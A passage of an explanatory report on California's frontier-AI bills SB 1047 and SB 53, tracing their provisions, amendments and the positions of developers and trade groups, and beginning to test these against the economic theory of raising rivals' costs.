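# Do AI developers' positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 fit the theory of raising rivals' costs?

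## The two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 to reduce the risk of catastrophe from the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Critics of AI regulation had predicted that the largest AI companies would back such laws because rich companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups can. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a firm gains by making its competitors' costs rise more than its own. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

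Training a large AI model means adjusting the many numbers, called weights, that make it up. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations, a hundred trillion trillion. The smallest data center that SB 1047 treated as a "computing cluster", one capable of 10^20 operations a second, would need about twelve days at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at the threshold scale. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, as opposed to an entrant. A frontier developer need not be an incumbent, because a new company with enough money for one very large training run becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts the run.

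### SB 1047 from February to August 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes the bill as it stood on March 20. It applied to any "covered model", then defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or could reasonably be expected to match such a model on common benchmarks, with no minimum cost. The benchmark test mattered particularly for small companies. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance tends to fall over time, so a company could in principle have built a covered model with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

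Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, to do as much damage through autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human, or to pose a threat of comparable severity. The developer also had to allow for what outside experts might later do to the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). It then had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator inside the state's Department of Technology. A developer that could not make the determination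 could still train the model if no unreasonable risk remained, but it had to have cybersecurity protections, be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, test the model after training and submit a yearly certification.

The early bill also regulated prices. It would have required any developer selling access to a covered model, and any operator of a large computing cluster, to publish a uniform price schedule and refrain from "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or access. This clause directly concerned competition, and it would have benefited customers by restricting the big sellers of models and computing power.

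The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. By its next hearing, on June 18, it covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for that hearing, defends the bill as "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to be doing. If so, the extra cost to an established developer would have been small, though the analysis doesn't estimate it. The committee's own amendments placed the Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor starting in 2028.

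In August, after criticism from the industry, Wiener amended the bill heavily. IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, singles out the loss of the Frontier Model Division and of the perjury penalty. A comparison of the June text with the one that passed shows that several other things had gone too:

- The Frontier Model Division. Safety protocols and incident reports would go to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations, with a board enlarged to nine members approving them.
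- The penalty of perjury. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an ordinary statement of compliance.
- The standard of "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a dangerous model. "Reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, replaced it.
- The rules on prices and access.
- Deletion of a model and its weights as a named remedy.
- Duties on cheap fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would become a developer in its own right only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing.

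One change made the bill stricter by moving the start date for outside audits from 2028 to 2026. But the version companies were asked about in August was still much milder than the one they had seen in the spring, so a company's position on one version is weak evidence of its position on the other.

### What SB 1047 required when it passed

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, based on average market prices as the developer reasonably assessed them when training began. It also covered models fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. The final bill no longer included the benchmark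 test. A start-up could therefore avoid the developer duties by spending no more than $100 million on any single training run and no more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model.

A developer above the threshold had to meet most of its duties before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats" (in practice, well-resourced hackers such as state agencies). It also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, name senior staff to carry it out, and review it every year. The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a category close to the spring version's list of hazards, and state when the developer would shut the model down.

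SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had already downloaded. This limit mattered for open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. Other duties did extend to copies outside the developer's control. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some modified ones, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This duty weighed more heavily on open developers than on those that sell access through their own servers, because a company that publishes weights cannot easily supervise what others do with them.

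After a model's release, the bill required its developer to conduct annual reassessments, undergo an annual independent audit from January 1, 2026, send the Attorney General a signed statement each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Operators of computing clusters also had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

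The whistleblower clauses protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks, and the protection extended to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

Only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047's main provisions. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million line, those caps came to about $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. Lawyers and lobbyists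 argued a great deal about pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for failing to take precautions before any harm has occurred. The final bill kept some of it, through injunctions and fines for imminent threats, but poor paperwork alone did not expose a developer to the percentage fines.

Under SB 1047's liability provisions, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Each large company's safety practices would have become evidence in a case against the others. A developer that already spent heavily on safety could have expected to do better in that comparison than one that spent little.

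The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to support research and innovation for the public benefit, subject to later funding by the Legislature. The cluster would have lowered costs for some newcomers.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

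His main objection was to how the bill chose its targets. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any framework had to rest on empirical evidence about where the technology was heading.

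In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. But he never objected that the bill would entrench big companies at the expense of small ones. If anything, he complained that it exempted the small ones.

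### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and later rewrote it around the group's recommendations.

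SB 53 replaced SB 1047's safety requirements with disclosure requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter than the final one. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28, 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual outside audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold to exempt smaller start-ups, and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, a capability SB 1047 would have required.

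The committee's second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated September 11, lists the concessions Wiener then made to opponents. He dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. Developers would no longer have to publish assessments of the risks from models they use only internally, and would instead give the state confidential summaries. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the amended bill 59–7 on September 12 and the Senate concurred 29–8 on September 13.

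The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is a tiered rule, meaning it exempts small firms or requires less of them. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications. The definition has no cost test and no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding this category by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

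SB 53 places the most duties on large frontier developers. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators, responds to safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework, review it yearly, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as weapons assistance, autonomous crime or escape from human control.

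Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report contains mostly basic product information: a website, a contact channel, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Companies that already publish "system cards", the technical descriptions released with many models, can include the information there.

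SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The final text has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Its whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a much smaller group than in SB 1047.

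Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. But a large frontier developer can be fined even if nobody is hurt, for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about its risks, or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation.

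SB 1047 would have had courts judge a company against its peers, whereas SB 53 has each company write its own framework, which the state then enforces. That shifts the likely burden toward developers that had published little, as the Legislature intended. It noted in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Wiener's office described the aim as a "level playing field".

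SB 53 did not resolve the main objection in Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, so its heavier duties do not cover a small company's dangerous model, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in that its duties were lighter and it had the working group's report behind it.

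Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while leaving room for innovation. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on January 1, 2027. The later provisions include annual public reports on incidents and an annual review by the Department of Technology of whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI. The department can only recommend changes, so changing the thresholds requires a new act of the Legislature.

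Enforcement of SB 53 will be modest. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports a Department of Justice estimate of $1.1 million in the first fiscal year, then about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. SB 53 also revives the CalCompute plan, again only if the Legislature funds it, and it overrides local ordinances adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. This override is a small instance of preemption, the displacement of one government's law by a higher one's. Both bills address the larger question of federal preemption only in a clause that yields to federal law where it applies.

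| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 as signed (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; fine-tuners of such models at 3×10^25 operations and above $10 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included |
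| What they owe | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; published safety protocol; shutdown capability; annual audit; incident reports in 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk; whistleblower protection. Cluster operators must identify large customers | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; whistleblower protection. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
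| Who enforces | Attorney General, with the Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models setting thresholds and audit rules | Attorney General, with the Office of Emergency Services receiving incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | For developers, 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent for later violations, where there is harm or an imminent threat; damages and punitive damages on top | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

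## What each developer said about the bills

The usual summary of the fight over SB 1047, that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Anthropic supported it, gets each company's lean about right but is too simple for testing the theory of raising rivals' costs. Meta registered "concerns" rather than opposition. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm, but never asked him to sign it. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in a personal post, not in a statement from xAI. The summary also doesn't apply to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed outright and Meta praised after the Legislature passed it.

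A company can express a view on a California bill in several ways, and some count for more than others. The most formal is a registered position, which a legislative committee records at the end of its analysis of the bill. The usual labels are "support", "support if amended", "oppose unless amended" and "oppose". An organization that registers "oppose unless amended" opposes the current text but offers to drop its opposition if lawmakers make the changes it wants. Letters to lawmakers are the best evidence of what those changes are. Remarks to reporters and posts on social media are less formal. Trade associations also write letters and register positions, but their members often disagree with one another.

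### Objections to SB 1047

Trade associations took positions on SB 1047 before the large AI developers did. For its hearing on June 18, 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 organizations opposed to the bill and no large AI developer on either side. The 19 included the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and technology groups such as TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They also included groups with no obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. BSA, which represents software companies, registered its position as "oppose unless amended".

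CalChamber, writing for a coalition, objected to vague requirements, possible criminal liability, and penalties for failing to foresee what other people might do with a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, was one of the early critics to argue that SB 1047 protected big companies. It said the bill, as then drafted, treated models built on top of the largest existing models more leniently than new ones, which would "entrench the largest incumbent players".

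Meta was the first large developer to object at length. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter citing "significant concerns", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that Meta shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely, but he argued that the bill required companies to meet testing standards that did not yet exist and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the open-source objection concerned its own business directly. Sherman also argued that the bill would make it harder for small businesses and start-ups to compete. Wiener replied that the bill didn't cover start-ups or ban open sourcing.

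Google and Meta registered their positions after the June hearing. Citing the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that Google opposed the bill unless amended, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it fully. The newsletter also noted that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill.

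Meta's label, "concerns", is the mildest of the three, but its language was no milder than Google's. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted in LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Meta didn't propose changes that would satisfy it, at least in public. In August its California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", and the company declined to discuss the new amendments with the Los Angeles Times (2024). Google's label implied that it would have accepted some version of the bill, but it was still opposed when Newsom vetoed it, so the two companies' positions differed little in practice.

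OpenAI came out against the bill last. It had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, set out its position in a letter to Wiener on August 21, copied to Newsom. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had released the amended bill the week before, so OpenAI was rejecting the milder version. The letter's subject line included the word "OPPOSE" without "unless amended" (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions and said the company supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely. He mainly objected that the federal government, not a state, should regulate such systems, but he accepted that states could make rules on matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

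Kwon did not argue that the bill favored large companies over small ones, and he did not name a clause whose removal would have changed OpenAI's position. He repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. He also listed federal measures that OpenAI backed, including a bill to give the new U.S. AI Safety Institute congressional support. As he described them, none would have put duties on OpenAI like those in SB 1047.

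Microsoft's position is less clear. In August, Robyn Hines, its senior director of state government affairs, told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that the company had taken no position on the bill. She said it would prefer federal legislation but would keep working with Wiener (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). But LAist listed Microsoft, Meta and Google among the companies that had sent lawmakers lengthy letters. Both reports can be right, because a company can raise objections without registering a position. Microsoft probably wasn't indifferent to the bill.

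The trade associations also still opposed the bill after the August amendments. On August 23, in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, the coalition told Assembly members that it remained strongly opposed and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. It acknowledged the changes to the perjury penalty and to the timing of training, but argued that most of its core complaints remained, including two about competition. The first was that the costs would flow downstream to start-ups, which would lose the chance to build on the most capable models. The second was that a threshold based on computing power and cost would miss dangerous models that were cheaper to build. Both claims can be true, but the first suggests that the bill would hurt small companies, while the second suggests that it would favor them by not covering them.

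Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. The opponents included AI companies, trade groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco Mayor London Breed.

An association's opposition to a bill doesn't show what any particular member wanted, so it can't fill gaps in the companies' own positions. It is only decent evidence that no powerful member insisted on supporting the bill. Transformer pointed out that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against SB 1047 themselves or members of groups that were, but cautioned that members don't necessarily share a group's views. Anthropic, for example, was about to propose a version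 of the bill that it would support.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X on August 26, 2024. He wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Pluribus News said he "tepidly endorsed" it, which seems fair.

Musk wrote the post in a personal capacity, and the committee lists from June 2024 and September 2025 have no entry for xAI. Since he controlled the company, his post is good evidence that xAI would not have fought the bill. It is weaker evidence that xAI had worked out how the bill would affect its own or its competitors' costs, because he didn't discuss particular provisions as the other companies did in their letters.

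### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, sent two letters on SB 1047. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote the first on July 23, 2024, to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic labeled the letter "support if amended" and said it did not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024).

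Dempsey accepted what he called the bill's "safety core", the idea that companies at the frontier should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. He wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by themselves. He added that Anthropic had applied its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

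Dempsey objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. The July bill required protocols to meet a legal standard and let the state sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. He argued that nobody yet knew what the best practices were. Anthropic's own policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it. He also objected to the new Frontier Model Division, which would have had broad powers but no experience building frontier models, and to provisions that had little to do with catastrophe.

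He proposed a deterrence model instead, which would work in three steps:

1. Companies training models that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by making sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent whether they followed them.
3. If a catastrophe happened, and a company's protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

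Dempsey called the third step the core of the proposal. A court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. But he argued that developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse to help, so developers should have a duty to look into such uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

The letter came with a detailed list of changes. The table below compares the main ones with the bill as Wiener amended it in August.

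| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | Did the amended bill do it? |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly. The Attorney General could still seek court orders under the whole bill before any harm, and audits remained compulsory |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
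| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Partly. The division went, but the agency inherited some of its powers, including binding rules for auditors |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Yes |
| Remove the duty on cloud providers to identify large customers | No |
| Restrict whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol, and exclude contractors | No |
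| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with a few securely stored copies | Partly. Deletion was no longer a named remedy |
| Count a fine-tuner as a developer only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly. The bill used $10 million without the percentage |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | No |

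Dempsey also asked for less exacting rules on reproducible tests, clearer permission for outside testing, and an exemption for authorized military and intelligence work. He wanted the threshold to move only upward, which would have reduced the number of companies covered over time. He said the fine-tuning request was meant to confine the duties to "larger, better resourced companies". Anthropic criticized the whistleblower provisions more openly than its competitors did. LAist found that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about those provisions in their long letters, while Anthropic wanted to narrow them because it feared that spurious complaints would leak intellectual property.

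Anthropic got much of what it wanted, and TechRepublic credited the amendments to the company in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Wiener told KQED that he had also drawn on advice from safety groups, academics and start-ups, and that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom. He rejected enough of Anthropic's requests that it is hard to see the August bill as the company's own.

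Dempsey had said that Anthropic was committed to supporting the bill if lawmakers made all the changes it wanted, but that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. They made only some, so the commitment never took effect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the second letter to Newsom on August 21, the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as halfway between its own version and the original. Amodei wrote that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this.

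Amodei listed three benefits. First, every covered company would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, which mattered because some companies had none and others had been vague about theirs. Second, liability would depend partly on the quality of a company's protocol, which would encourage good ones. Third, companies would have to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in making models more capable. He called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours" and noted that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large laboratories while largely exempting smaller players. He wrote that, as a company that invested heavily in safety, Anthropic wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry".

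That passage is probably the closest any developer came to describing an advantage over its rivals. But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors to be safer could have written it too, so the wording alone is not enough to show why Anthropic wrote it.

Amodei's worries were mostly the same as in July. He feared that the agency's rules for auditors could bring back prescriptive enforcement indirectly, and he thought the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions left room for overreach. KQED had overstated the change when it reported that the amended bill no longer let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Amodei also listed the requests on cloud customers, incident reporting and whistleblowers that Wiener had turned down. He thought the resulting burdens were manageable if the state implemented the law sensibly.

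The last part of the letter discussed AI regulation in general, whether or not Newsom signed the bill. Amodei asked for rules that could adapt quickly and thought that more prescriptive ones might make sense in as little as two or three years. He warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so he also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability, insurance or private regulators. He blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had been slow to cut burdens that did nothing for safety.

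People have disagreed ever since about whether this counts as support. The press mostly treated it as support. Campus Technology titled its article *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and Fortune wrote more carefully that Anthropic "became more supportive" after the amendments. The argument for neutrality is that Amodei did not write that Anthropic supported the bill or ask Newsom to sign it, and that Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs the company's policy work, said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

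Anthropic's letter was formally neutral on SB 1047 but leaned toward it, since a governor choosing between a signature and a veto would take "benefits likely outweigh its costs" as a mild reason to sign. However, a company that thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing might reasonably prefer to wait for a better one. Anthropic is therefore a weak example of a large company backing SB 1047, whichever theory the example is meant to support.

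### SB 53

Anthropic was much clearer about SB 53, which it endorsed on September 8, 2025, three days after Wiener's last major amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. It was also the only large AI company that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in support for the September 11 hearing.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the law would formalize what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and that without it companies might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete.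 It also approved of exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which it thought should not carry unnecessary burdens.

SB 53 included much of what Wiener had refused Anthropic a year earlier: a 15-day reporting period, whistleblower protections that exclude contractors, and no requirement that cloud providers identify their customers. Its enforcement rules are close to Dempsey's first two steps, because the state holds companies to frameworks they write themselves.

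SB 53 omits the third step. It creates no new liability for harm, so a company with a poor framework faces no more liability after a catastrophe than it would without the bill. Anthropic therefore endorsed a bill that lacked what it had called the core of its own proposal. The improvements it suggested did not include liability. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail on companies' tests and mitigations, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

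OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, before the final amendments, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had already signed up to a comparable federal or European framework. Some observers have counted this as opposition to SB 53. OpenAI wasn't helping the bill pass, but asking for another way to comply is much milder than its "OPPOSE" on SB 1047 the previous August, and OpenAI does not appear on the committee's September list.

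Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not listed either. The committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so a missing name is weak evidence of neutrality. After the Legislature passed SB 53, Meta said the bill was a step in the right direction with room for improvement. After Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. KQED took this as a sign that "other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort", but Meta is the only other developer it quotes. A company risks very little by praising a bill after the vote, so Meta's statements suggest that it could accept the law, not that it wanted it.

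The trade associations still opposed SB 53, though less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and CalChamber and a coalition of technology associations as opposed unless amended. By September the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Association were also listed as opponents. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet remained opposed unless amended, and their joint letter discusses the September 5 text, so their opposition applied to that version of the bill.

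In their joint letter, the associations objected that SB 53 should regulate "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models, and quoted the governor's working group in support. They complained that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, though it also places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. The objection matters a great deal for the theory because CCIA's members include Google and Meta, so an association of large companies was arguing that a rule was too easy on small ones. Anthropic, the developer most often accused of wanting to burden start-ups, praised the exemption for smaller companies.

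The associations' objection to the exemption does not mean they wanted more regulation overall. They also asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, more flexible incident reporting, fewer disclosures and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They may have objected to the exemption out of serious concern about safety, to share the burden, or to add another argument against a bill they disliked.

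After the signing, Clark said that federal standards were still essential but that California had created "a strong framework". Ahmad Thomas, who runs the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, said his organization would keep working with the state so that new rules did not unduly burden innovative companies. KQED reported both statements.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Registered "oppose unless amended" after the June 18 hearing; critical letter to lawmakers | No registered position as of September 11 |
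| Meta | June: letter citing "significant concerns"; then registered "concerns". August: called the bill hard to fix | No registered position as of September 11; favorable remarks after passage and after signing on September 29 |
| OpenAI | August 21: letter headed "OPPOSE" | August: letter asking Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European frameworks; no registered position as of September 11 |
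| Microsoft | Letter to lawmakers; in August, told KQED it had no position | No registered position as of September 11 |
| Anthropic | July 23: "support if amended". August 21: benefits "likely outweigh" costs, but not certain | September 8: endorsement. September 11: registered support |
| Musk and xAI | August 26: lukewarm personal endorsement from Musk; none from xAI on the June 18 list | No registered position for xAI as of September 11 |
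| CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA | June 18: registered opposition. August 23: CalChamber's coalition still strongly opposed | September 11: registered "oppose unless amended" |
| Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group | June 18: registered opposition | July and September 11: registered opposition |

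## How a firm can gain from a rule that costs its rivals more

A rule that raises costs throughout an industry usually leaves the firms in it worse off. A firm can still gain if its rivals' costs rise more than its own, because the rivals then sell less and the firm can charge a higher price. But a somewhat larger increase for rivals is often not enough. In a simple model with two equal firms, the rival's costs have to rise more than twice as much as the firm's own for the firm to gain. If the rule exempts the rival, the firm loses.

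### When a costly rule pays

Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, credit the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman with the first formal model of raising rivals' costs as a strategy. Salop and Scheffman were writing about antitrust law, where the usual concern was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, then raises its prices. Predatory pricing is risky because the losses come first and the later profits may never arrive. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can avoid this problem by raising its rivals' costs instead. Rivals with higher costs cut their output quickly, so the firm can raise its price or sell more right away, even if no rival closes.

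One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a coal industry dispute that Oliver Williamson analyzed in 1968. A large coal producer had allegedly encouraged a labor union to push up wages across the industry. The large producers relied more on machinery and the small ones more on labor, so higher wages raised the small producers' costs more. Salop and Scheffman thought government rules could have the same effect. A mandatory product standard, for example, might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

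In their model, one dominant firm competes with a "fringe" of firms that are each too small to influence the price. The dominant firm sells to whatever demand the fringe leaves over. When a rule makes it more expensive for the fringe to produce extra units, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. The rule also raises the dominant firm's own average cost. If the price rises by more than that cost does, the firm's profit rises even at the same output, and adjusting its output may raise profit further.

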